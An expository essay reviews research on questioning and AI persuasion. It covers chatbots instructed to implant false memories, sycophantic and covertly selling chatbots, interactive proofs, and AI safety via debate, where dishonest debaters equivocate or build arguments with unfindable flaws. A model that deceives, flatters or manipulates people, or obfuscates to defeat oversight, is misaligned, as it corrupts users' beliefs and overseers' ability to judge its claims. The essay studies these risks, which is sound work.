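Cross-examination can also bring out the truth, as its defenders say. The American jurist John Henry Wigmore argued in 1904 that it was a powerful means of doing so. *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports* describes a test in which adults coached some children to report a misdeed they had not seen or to deny one they had. Most of the coached children did so in the first interview. Cross-examination then drew the truth from them more often than repeating the first interview did. But it also led uncoached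 children to take back true accusations. Leading questions push people to abandon their position, which helps the truth only when that position is false. A questioner who does not already know which answers are false cannot tell which effect he is having.

Courts have tried to improve the questions by adding an intermediary, who helps a child and a lawyer understand each other. The study *Intermediaries and cross-examination resilience in children* cites transcripts from Australia, England, New Zealand, Scotland and the United States that show heavy use of closed, repeated and suggestive questions.

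### An AI that asks

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), including Loftus, had a chatbot play the police interviewer. They showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery, which viewers could not pause. A control group then went straight to the memory test, while three other groups of 50 first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One group filled in an online form, another typed answers to a chatbot that followed a fixed script, and the third answered a chatbot running on GPT-4, which commented on every reply.

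One misleading question was whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car, although the robbers had come on foot. Answering either yes or no meant accepting that there was a car. When one participant said yes, the GPT-4 chatbot told him he was correct, added that the camera had probably recorded the vehicle and perhaps the robbers' faces, and praised his attention to detail. Another participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match the records and that only a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. There was no tattoo, but the participant later reported having seen one.

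In Chan and colleagues' memory test, the control group accepted 10.8 per cent of the five false details, the group with the form 21.6 per cent, the group with the scripted chatbot 26.8 per cent and the group with the GPT-4 chatbot 36.4 per cent. The difference between the form and the scripted chatbot could be due to chance, so putting the same questions in a chat window did little by itself. Most of the extra harm came from the replies between the questions. The researchers had instructed the GPT-4 chatbot to confirm the false details and to tell people who rejected them that their answers did not fit the evidence or what most people had said.

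A week later the GPT-4 group still accepted 36.8 per cent of the false details, and was more confident about them than the control group. Unlike the cross-examined children, these witnesses had not recovered. The gap between the groups had narrowed, though, because the control group's figure had risen to 20.4 per cent. The memory test's questions about things like the tattoo may have been mildly suggestive themselves, which could explain the rise.

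Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) found in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* that questions can help the person answering them. They asked 204 people to judge whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. Some participants got no help, some got explanations from an AI system that was always correct, and others got the same kind of information phrased as a question. The people who got questions were better at spotting flawed statements than either of the other groups, even though the explanations gave the right answer. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people want more information before making up their minds.

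The two experiments are compatible, as an invented example shows. Suppose someone reads that crime fell in a town after it installed cameras, and that the cameras therefore prevented crime. An AI system could ask whether the fall in crime after the cameras arrived shows that the cameras caused it, or it could ask how much of the fall the cameras caused. Both questions are short and on the same subject, but the reader has to examine the inference to answer the first and accept it to answer the second.

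The questions that Chan and colleagues used presupposed a car or a tattoo while asking about something else, and the witnesses could not go back to the video to check. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, people judged whether a conclusion followed from its reasons, which they could work out from the statement itself. A question helped them because it left the reasoning to them and they had the information they needed.

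The system that asked these helpful questions was also right every time. Questions that merely made people more suspicious would also help them reject flawed statements, but might lead them to reject sound ones too. An AI system that mistook a good argument for a flawed one could use the same gentle question to cast doubt on it. Still, Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for people who design AI products, already recommends the technique to make a system's limits clear.

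### What later experiments add

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, varied the false-memory experiment by having a chatbot discuss an article instead of interrogating a witness. They had 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the United Kingdom. Some then read an AI-written summary of the article, and others discussed the article with a chatbot. The summary or chatbot was either honest or misleading, with false points mixed in among true ones. When later asked which points had been in the original article, people who had talked with the misleading chatbot had the most false memories.

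The comparison with the misleading summary is less certain. Pataranutaporn and colleagues say that the summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih's (2026) news report on the experiment, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, says the increase was small enough to be due to chance. With 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Hedrih also reports that people who talked with the misleading chatbot had the least confidence in their memories, whereas the GPT-4 witnesses had become more confident in their false ones. The frequent confirmation the witnesses received after their answers may explain the difference.

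Experiments on deceptive explanations support the point about checking. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025) reports on 589 people who judged news headlines with an AI system's help. Deceptive explanations changed their beliefs more than honest ones did, but explanations with an obvious logical fault were less effective. People could notice a bad inference in an explanation even though they could not easily check the facts behind the headline.

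Other researchers are building chatbots that teach people to notice such faults. In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026), people compare two chatbots designed for Socratic questioning and say, among other things, which one challenged them more with counterarguments and questions about their assumptions. Such ratings are useful to a designer, but people might also rate a clever questioner highly after being misled by one.

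None of these experiments tests how well a chatbot could persuade as Socrates does, by winning a series of concessions and then drawing the conclusion. Persuasion researchers have mostly instructed their chatbots to supply information. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), for instance, the chatbot plays a canvasser who specialises in information, because earlier tests had found this the most effective approach. The evidence from witnesses suggests that an AI system using questions alone would persuade best where people answer from memory and the questions contain the disputed facts.

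### What the person who asks leaves to the adviser

A person who questions an adviser avoids most of these dangers, because nobody is drawing concessions from him. Experiments that compare people's answers with a known truth can test whether this helps him reach the right answer more often. But he still depends on the adviser in several ways, even when he asks every question.

The adviser decides which facts to mention. Suppose a man asks whether a medicine is safe, and the adviser replies that most people tolerate it well. This may be true but leave out that the medicine reacts badly with another drug he takes. Only someone who had heard of such reactions would think to ask about them, so the man could hear many true answers without learning the fact he needs.

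An adviser with something to sell has a reason to choose its facts carefully. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot promoted sponsored products to people who were choosing what to take. Even when the researchers labelled these products and told people beforehand that the chatbot would promote some of them, 55.5 per cent chose a sponsored one, only slightly fewer than without the warning. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal that it was trying to persuade, the figure fell to 40.7 per cent, perhaps because a chatbot that must not seem to be selling cannot push as hard. But the people it persuaded valued their choices at least as much as people who had chosen freely, so they had no regret to alert them to the persuasion.

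Disclosure may have more effect in other settings. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. Participants exchanged two to six rounds of messages with the chatbot, and the model had no information about who had been warned, so it could not change its approach for them. The two results differ in degree, and people may care less that someone is trying to persuade them when they are choosing a product than when they are discussing an issue.

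The adviser also decides how to frame an answer, and the asker often reveals which framing he would like. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants talked with a chatbot for between two and a half and four minutes before making a decision. A participant might begin by writing that he was leaning towards sending a substantial amount. The two versions of the chatbot differed only in their instructions, and the more flattering one was told to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide". With either version, he would see a helpful reply to his own question. He could protect himself a little by asking without saying which way he leans, or by asking again in a new conversation as if he leaned the other way, to check whether the advice follows his leaning.

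Sometimes the mistaken assumption comes from the person seeking advice. A patient who asks how many days before a dental appointment he should stop taking a drug has assumed that he should stop. The chatbot slipped a car into its question to the witnesses, but here the patient supplies the doubtful assumption himself. The adviser can answer the question or challenge the assumption, and a patient who is given a number of days will probably take it as confirmation. *What Patients Really Ask* (Xiong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied such assumptions by looking up the 200 most prescribed medications in the United States and collecting the questions Google lists under "People Also Ask".

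Those questions appear to the patient as suggestions. He can ask one by clicking on it, and he may accept its assumption along with its wording. Many chatbots also end their answers by suggesting what to ask next. The user still asks the questions, but the chatbot has begun to choose them, and its suggestion may lead the user away from a question that would have exposed a weakness in its answer.

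At 462d of the *Gorgias*, Socrates told Polus to ask him what art cookery is, and Polus did. Socrates answered that it was no art at all, which led to his comparison of cookery with rhetoric.

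## When can a weaker questioner catch a stronger liar?

Socrates told Polus what to ask about cookery, so Polus learned only what Socrates wanted to tell him. A questioner who knows less than his adviser needs questions that no liar, however clever, can answer reliably. Computer scientists have found such questions for some kinds of claim and can prove how well they work.

The idea comes from *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985), in which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff contrasted proofs "written down in a book" with proofs explained in class, where listeners can ask questions at crucial points. Writing a proof down is harder, they remarked, because the writer has to answer every possible question in advance. In their model, a prover with unlimited computing power claims that a statement is true. A verifier with much less computing power questions the prover, sometimes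 tossing coins to decide what to ask, and then accepts or rejects the claim.

An interactive proof must be complete and sound. It is complete if an honest prover can almost always convince the verifier of a true statement. It is sound if no prover, whatever his strategy, has more than a tiny chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Socrates wanted a witness with knowledge, goodwill and frankness, but the prover needs only knowledge. The verifier does not have to trust him, or even know who he is, as long as its own coin tosses are random.

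### Two balls

A well-known illustration uses a colour-blind man and two balls that look the same to him. His friend says one is red and the other green. The man shows his friend a ball in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls. Then he shows them again and asks whether he swapped them.

If the balls differ in colour, the friend can answer correctly every time. If they are identical, he can only guess, and he will be right half the time. His chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is

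(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

and after twenty rounds it is less than one in a million. Long chains of questions were dangerous for Polus because each one was another chance to grant something false. Here each extra question is another chance for the liar to slip.

The man never sees the colours, but he knows the right answer to every question he asks because he decided it himself. The test shows him that the balls differ, but not that one is red, as his friend claimed, because the friend might be telling them apart by a scratch.

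Goldwasser and colleagues gave an example of the same kind with numbers, using arithmetic that returns to zero at a fixed number, as a clock does. The prover claims that a number *x* is not a square. The verifier squares some random numbers and tosses a coin for each, sending the square for heads and the square multiplied by *x* for tails. If *x* is not a square, the multiplied numbers are not squares either, so the prover can tell how each coin landed. If *x* is a square, everything he receives is a random square, and he has to guess each toss.

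### What a written proof cannot do

If the colour-blind man swapped the balls on every second round, a friend who knew this could pass the test with identical balls. In any interactive proof with predictable questions, the prover can work out the whole conversation beforehand and hand it over as a text for the verifier to read alone, so the interaction adds nothing. Texts like this can settle the problems in a class called NP, where every "yes" has a proof short enough to check quickly, such as a completed sudoku.

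In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, showed that an efficient verifier who asks random questions can check answers to every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They include deciding whether the first player can force a win in many board games, where a written proof might have to give a reply to every possible line of play. Most researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

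Shamir's proof relies on a method called sum-check, which a questioner can use to expose a false total without adding up the whole sum. In a small example, the prover has to give the total of *x* + *y* + 2*xy* over the four cases where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The values are 0, 1, 1 and 4, so the total is 6, but a lying prover says 7.

1. The verifier asks for a formula that gives the total over both values of *y* for any *x*. The true formula is 4*x* + 1, which gives 1 and 5, adding up to 6. The liar needs a formula that adds up to 7, so he offers 5*x* + 1.
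2. The verifier picks a random value of *x* between 0 and 100, say 10. The liar's formula gives 51, so he must now defend 51 as the total for *x* = 10. The true total is 41.
3. The verifier asks for a formula in *y* when *x* is 10. The true one is 21*y* + 10. The liar needs one that adds up to 51, so he offers 31*y* + 10.
4. The verifier picks a random value of *y*, say 7. The liar's formula gives 227. The verifier puts 10 and 7 into the original expression, gets 157, and rejects the claim.

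The true and false formulas are different straight lines, so they cross at most once. The liar escapes only if the verifier happens to pick the crossing point, which has a chance of at most 1 in 101 in each round. Adding up the four numbers would be easier in this example. But with a hundred variables there are more than 10³⁰ cases to add up, while the verifier needs only a hundred rounds.

Both tests work because the prover cannot foresee the questions, his answers bind him, and the verifier can check the last step himself. The friend cannot say afterwards that he meant something else by "swapped", and the liar who offered 5*x* + 1 is stuck with 51. The colour-blind man remembers what he did with the balls, and the other verifier only has to put two numbers into an expression. A patient who asks his doctor "Are you sure?" has none of these advantages. The doctor can expect the question and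 qualify his answer later, and the patient cannot check it.

### Time for one check

Even a listener who can check facts may have time to check only a few. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) studied a speaker who wants his request accepted whatever the facts are, and a listener who can check only one fact. The speaker might be a consultant who wants a project to go ahead regardless of its merits.

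One of their examples has three yes-or-no facts, such as whether an applicant did well in each of three past jobs. The employer wants to hire him only if he did well in at least two. All eight possible records are equally likely, and the employer has time to call only one former boss.

The best fixed rule is to hire anyone who can produce a good reference from the first or second job. Every deserving applicant passes, but so do those who did well only in the first job or only in the second. The employer is wrong about two records in eight, or 25 per cent.

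The employer does better if he asks the applicant to name two jobs he did well and tosses a coin to decide which boss to call. Deserving applicants always pass, and an applicant with no good job always fails. Someone with exactly one good job will name it along with a bad one and get through half the time. Three of the eight possible records have exactly one good job, so the employer expects to be wrong in one and a half cases out of eight, or about 19 per cent. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better.

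They also show why some error must remain. Suppose there are only two jobs and the employer wants someone who did both well. An applicant who did only the first job well, or only the second, can make the same claim as one who did both well. Whatever the employer does, he must either turn away the honest applicant or give at least one of the two impostors a chance of being hired. The chances of error for these three applicants therefore add up to at least 1. The colour-blind man can make his error as small as he likes by asking again, but the employer has only one call.

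In another of their examples, a lawyer claims that the two witnesses against his client contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one. The judge cannot learn from either testimony alone whether the two conflict. But if the lawyer must first report what each witness says, the judge can pick one at random and check whether the lawyer reported it correctly. If each testimony has three equally likely versions, the judge errs in one case in six under this rule, compared with two in nine under the best fixed rule. A person consulting an adviser could likewise ask for all the reasons first, then choose one to look up.

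### Checking an AI adviser by hand

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, apply the theory to a person who questions a large language model, the kind of AI system behind most chatbots. In their example, a conference organiser wants to confirm that a schedule the model has approved has no conflicts. She picks one of its requirements at random, such as a speaker's free hours or a room's availability, and checks it against her own records. If the schedule has *J* requirements and at least one is broken, each check has at least a 1 in *J* chance of finding a fault, whatever the model says.

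Questions asked only for clarification do not count as evidence in this scheme. Asking why two sessions are in the same hall may help the organiser understand the schedule better, but it has no known chance of exposing a conflict.

If ten of fifty requirements are broken, fourteen random checks will find a fault about 96 per cent of the time. If only one is broken, the questioner needs about 150 random checks, with repeats, to be 95 per cent sure of finding it, so she would do better to check all fifty. Spot checks are therefore good at catching widespread errors but can easily miss a single lie. They worked in sum-check because the false formula was wrong at nearly every number the verifier could have picked.

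Unlike the verifier in the classical theory, a person also makes mistakes when checking. Zhang and colleagues reject a claim as soon as one check fails. If the organiser misreads her records in one check out of twenty, and each misreading looks like a conflict, a perfect schedule passes ten checks only about 60 per cent of the time. Asking more questions makes her more likely to reject a false claim, but also a true one.

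The model's answers can also influence what she asks next. The paper's remedy is to include a random check in each round with a probability fixed beforehand, so that she can still follow up an interesting answer. Zhang and colleagues tried question-and-answer reviews only with language models in both roles, so their trials cannot show how reliably people would check. Answers that the questioning model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

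### A word that changes its meaning

For most advice, nobody has a list of requirements to choose from at random. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using a second AI system to find the weak point. The two systems argue for opposing answers, and a person judges. One breaks its claim into parts, and the other disputes the part it identifies as false, which replaces the coin tosses that choose what to check in an interactive proof. They continue until they disagree about something small enough for the judge to check alone. If both play perfectly, an efficient judge can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE.

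In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with people standing in for the AI systems. They used physics puzzles that the debaters understood and the judges found confusing, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater argued honestly and the other defended a wrong answer. In free discussion, the dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or answered with other questions. Aristotle had let answerers say they did not understand, to protect them from tricks, but a liar can use the same defence.

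Making the debaters concentrate on one claim at a time exposed another problem. In Barnes and colleagues' simplest example, the dishonest debater says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). He argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two more between 5 and 10. If his opponent attacks the second part, he can say that "between" includes 5. If his opponent objects that he has counted 5 twice, he can say that "between" excludes 5.

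Their remedy is cross-examination. The questioner puts his question to a copy of the opponent saved at the moment the opponent made the claim, so the copy does not know which part will be attacked. He can ask the same question several times and show the judge the answers. In the example, the copy says that "between 5 and 10" means more than 5 and up to 10, which leaves only 7. A liar must either keep to one meaning, which makes part of his argument false, or give answers that contradict each other. In theory, this expands the problems debate can settle from the class PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are far too long for anyone to read.

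Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues suggested, but had not tested, a version with teams of two, in which one partner waits outside and later answers the question without having heard the rest of the debate. Someone using a chatbot can come closer to the original rule by pasting its claim into several new conversations and asking each time what an important word means. Agreement between the answers does not prove the claim, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

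### Flaws that nobody can find

Cross-examination forces a liar to commit to a whole argument, but the honest debater still has to find the fault in it. In a follow-up, *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A liar who wants to argue that it is prime picks a number in the middle and claims that there is no prime factor below it and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but cannot say which without knowing where a factor lies. The liar can then say that the mathematical proof that the test works also contains a mistake he cannot locate. The judge sees two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's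 contains an error.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would fool a careful judge, because the proof about the test is clearly easier to check than the search for factors. They were more worried by the physics puzzles, where they thought such arguments were possible for every question they had studied. To make one, the liar picks a supporting claim that an honest debater might make, which is probably true if his answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. He argues that the claim is true and supports his answer, then defends the claim with another chosen the same way, and so on. Eventually he is either defending something true or has enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

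Adeimantus said that Socrates' listeners could see that his conclusion was wrong but could not find the bad step. Under the rules of debate, such a listener would lose, because an argument stands if nobody can show a flaw in it.

This problem did not arise in the theory, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have ordinary limits, a judge can trust only what he could check from a written proof with the help of coin tosses. Most researchers think this class of problems is little or no larger than NP, so nearly all the benefit of questioning disappears. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves a related result, that a debate in which the honest opponent needs only limited computing power reduces to an argument by a single prover, with the same guarantees.

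### An opponent who need not find the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds to the problem by changing the opponent's task. The prover breaks a claim into a few subclaims, and the opponent, called the estimator, assigns each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks it down in the same way. This repeats until a person judges one small point. The prover gains points if the estimator's later probabilities, or the person's final judgement, move in the direction the prover named, and loses points if they move the other way.

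Suppose a liar claims that a large number is prime. He divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. The estimator knows from the quick test that there is a factor, and he happens to know that there is only one in these ranges. He gives each range a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor, but adds that exactly one range contains a factor. He therefore rejects the liar's conclusion even though he finds each step likely.

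If the prover picks a range at random and says that 90 per cent is too low, he gains 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 points once, so on average he gains nothing. Adeimantus would not have lost under this rule. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always find probabilities that stop a dishonest prover from profiting on average, using not much more computing than the prover does. The bound on the estimator's computing includes a factor that grows eightfold with each extra subclaim, so the prover has to divide his argument into only a few parts at a time.

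An honest prover with a delicate argument can lose, because an estimator can defeat the argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims. The protocol therefore guarantees success only for an honest prover whose argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. A chain of twenty steps that all have to be true has ρ = 20, because twenty 1 per cent risks can add up to 20 per cent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with a claim that most studies favour a drug, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is only 4.

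Hippias complained that Socrates' little questions were unfair to a case built from many pieces of evidence. Prover-estimator debate favours that kind of case over a long chain of inferences. Someone questioning a single adviser can apply the same idea by asking whether the conclusion would still hold if any one of the reasons were false.

Three of the researchers found and corrected a mistake in the definition of stability in the first version of the main theorem. The corrected guarantee against liars holds on average over the questions put to the debaters, so the result on a particular question can still be wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems, with guarantees that hold even in the worst case.

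*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions how much such theorems reveal about supervising AI systems. The paper argues that the PSPACE result describes which answers a debate could certify if the debaters played perfectly, but not whether training would teach a model to give those answers. The result therefore doesn't establish that a person could supervise a model able to solve problems in PSPACE. The paper wants to make what training would teach the central question of the theory.

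## Does an AI persuade more when people can talk back to it?

The proofs about provers and verifiers deal with claims that are true or false and with a questioner who picks his checks at random. People who discuss taxes or immigration with a chatbot can rarely check its claims that way. But they can stop the speaker and reply, which Socrates said nobody could do with a book. To find out what difference this makes, researchers have had some people talk with an AI system and others read a static message, a fixed text they cannot reply to. If the chance to reply protected people from persuasion, the conversations should have changed fewer minds than the messages.

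In the largest experiments, people's views changed more when they could talk back to the AI. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking with one of 19 language models. The researchers had told the models to argue for a set position on each of 707 issues. Participants had to stay for at least two turns, with one message from each side per turn, and could continue for up to ten. On average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes, though they would have received the same fee if they had left early.

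Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead, written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, two of OpenAI's models. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points (41 per cent) more than its message did. With GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points (52 per cent). These figures imply the messages moved opinion by about seven points and the conversations by a little over ten. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

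The difference was measured on so many people that it is unlikely to be due to chance. But being able to reply wasn't the only difference between the conversations and the messages. Most people can read 200 words in about a minute, so those who talked with a model spent several times as long on the subject and probably saw more arguments.

### Where the advantage disappears

Smaller studies that made the single message and the conversation more alike have found neither clearly more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues ran two experiments with GPT-4 in the United States in May 2024 for *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). One covered immigration, with 1,862 participants, and the other covered controversial political topics in schools, with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against the opinion each person started with. Some participants read a single message written for anyone,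 and others read one tailored to details such as their age, religion and party. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly. A fourth had six turns of motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the interviewer asks about a person's own experience and lets them find their own reasons to change.

Argyle and colleagues expected both kinds of conversation to persuade people more than both kinds of message. Most of the treatments moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points, but none clearly beat the generic message. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest, and it had no reliable effect on opinions about immigration. The researchers also had GPT-4o summarize in one sentence the main argument each participant had met. The summaries were much the same for every format, so people in the direct conversation could reply but heard roughly the same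 case as people who read the message.

Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about two points, so they would probably have noticed a three-point gap like the one in the British experiments. But all their effects were small, and a 41 per cent gain on a message that moves opinion by three points is only 1.2 points, which they could easily have missed. The two sets of results may therefore be more consistent than they seem, if conversation multiplies the effect of an argument instead of adding a fixed amount to it.

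Altay, Schwartz and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*, matched the content more exactly. They wrote replies to the most common objections to genetically modified food. Some participants saw all the replies at once, and others picked the ones they wanted from a chatbot. Attitudes to the food became much more favourable in both groups, especially among people who had been most hostile, and the chatbot had no detectable advantage over the list. This was a limited form of conversation, though, because participants could only choose from prepared replies and could not raise an unusual objection, as they could with a modern chatbot.

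In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) studied the freest conversations, which were in Hebrew. They asked 200 people five yes-or-no questions about policy in Israel, such as whether the state should tax foods high in saturated fat. Half then discussed the questions on the messaging service Telegram, with no limit on how much anyone wrote, and the other half read a paragraph on each question. In each format, half had a human partner or author and half had a bot running on GPT-4, and everyone knew in advance which. Afterwards, people who chatted with the bot changed 19.2 per cent of their answers, and people who read its paragraphs changed 18.4 per cent. With human partners and authors, the figures were 23.6 and 21.2 per cent.

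Havin and Kleinman take this as good evidence that the format makes no difference, but their experiment was too small to show that. Each group gave 250 answers. Even if all of these were independent, the result for the bot would be compatible with a real difference of six or seven points in either direction. The measure is also rough, since it counts any changed answer, even one that moved away from the partner's view. No group answered the questions twice without talking or reading in between, so some of the changes may be ordinary wavering.

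### What a longer conversation contains

The British experiments may help explain why their conversations did better. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight instructions at random. When they told a model only to be as persuasive as it could, opinion moved by 8.34 points. When they told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, opinion moved by 10.60. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two techniques that political campaigners value, did worse than the plain instruction. Moral reframing ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing begins by asking for the listener's views and hearing them out.

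The researchers counted the claims in each conversation that a fact-checker could test. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, a conversation would need about ten more claims than a message to be three points more persuasive. The average conversation in the experiments contained only 5.6 claims, although the strongest models made many more when told to use facts. So the number of claims probably explains only part of conversation's advantage over a message.

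A later experiment changed the amount of information and kept the number of replies the same. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in typed conversations about ten British policies. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The best human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses. The AI models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters.

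Debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to arrive, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and began at once. The average AI reply was somewhat longer than the speech on dung and oil that led Socrates to ask Protagoras for shorter answers. In the next round, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Coaching did not reliably improve their results. The researchers also made some of the AI models write messages of about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending. Under those limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

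The limits reduced the AI's effect on opinion by 4.2 points, from roughly 14. Conversations had almost the same number of turns with the limits (6.4 on average) as without them (6.5), but the number of checkable claims in each fell from about 37 to about 12. People had as many chances to answer back, and the AI persuaded them less because it said less or said it more slowly. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, since every short message was also a slow one, and the wait gave people time to think. It gives only modest support to Socrates' request for brevity, because an AI under the limits still moved opinion by nearly ten points.

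Tailoring seems to matter less than many people fear. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from using a person's background. In the 2025 British experiments, some models also received participants' written reasons for their opinions, and personal information of all kinds added 0.43 points on average. But a conversation can bring out objections that the person did not think to write down beforehand, and neither team tested how much answering such objections helps.

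Having to reply could make a person easier or harder to persuade. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory in psychology, people who think hard about good arguments are persuaded more deeply than people who skim them, so Argyle and colleagues expected conversation to be more persuasive. But a person who has to reply may also think of counterarguments. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may make this harder. If so, an AI may persuade partly because the person talking with it cannot keep up, a danger Aristotle warned answerers about when he described questioners who argue at length and at speed.

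### More claims, fewer of them true

If an AI persuades people with facts, they might at least come away from the conversation better informed, though how much better depends on whether the facts are right. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from their 2025 conversations on a scale from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as more accurate than not.

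The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. With GPT-4.5, the same instruction lowered accuracy from 70 to 56 per cent in one study and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and about 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

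Training a model to persuade had a similar effect on a smaller scale. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a participant's mind. At every turn the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive and reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Nobody had asked the models to say anything false, but the procedure chose replies without considering whether they were true.

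Hackenburg and colleagues also examined the 500 conversations that their analysis predicted would be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points and contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

Across the study's conditions, false claims added nothing to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. When they told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but persuaded people slightly less, though that difference could be due to chance. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims, since a model that has to keep finding new facts may run out of ones it knows well.

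In the 2026 experiments, too, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This pattern comes from the averages of only 13 groups of conversations, so it is weak evidence of how any one person decides what to believe. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders, so a persuasive AI does not have to be inaccurate. But the listeners in these experiments gave it little reason to be careful. People who had heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners' sense of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

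### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

The best-known experiment on AI persuasion used facts against false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they believed and explain their evidence for it. The researchers instructed the AI to talk each person out of the theory and gave it the person's explanation as the opening message, along with a rating of how strongly they believed the theory. According to ioplus' *AI chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the experiment had 2,190 participants and used GPT-4 Turbo.

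The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*. Afterwards, people rated their belief at about 66 out of 100, compared with about 80 in a control group that had chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic, such as firefighters. Semafor's *Conversations with AI chatbot significantly reduced conspiracy beliefs* (2024) reports a drop of about 20 per cent that lasted at least two months.

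This result contradicted a common view that evidence cannot persuade people who hold such beliefs. It does not show that the dialogue was necessary, because the control group talked about unrelated subjects and the experiment did not test whether a written rebuttal of the same reasons would have worked as well. But unlike Polus when Socrates chose the questions, each participant set the subject of the conversation with his own explanation, so the AI had to address the evidence he found convincing rather than whatever was easiest to refute.

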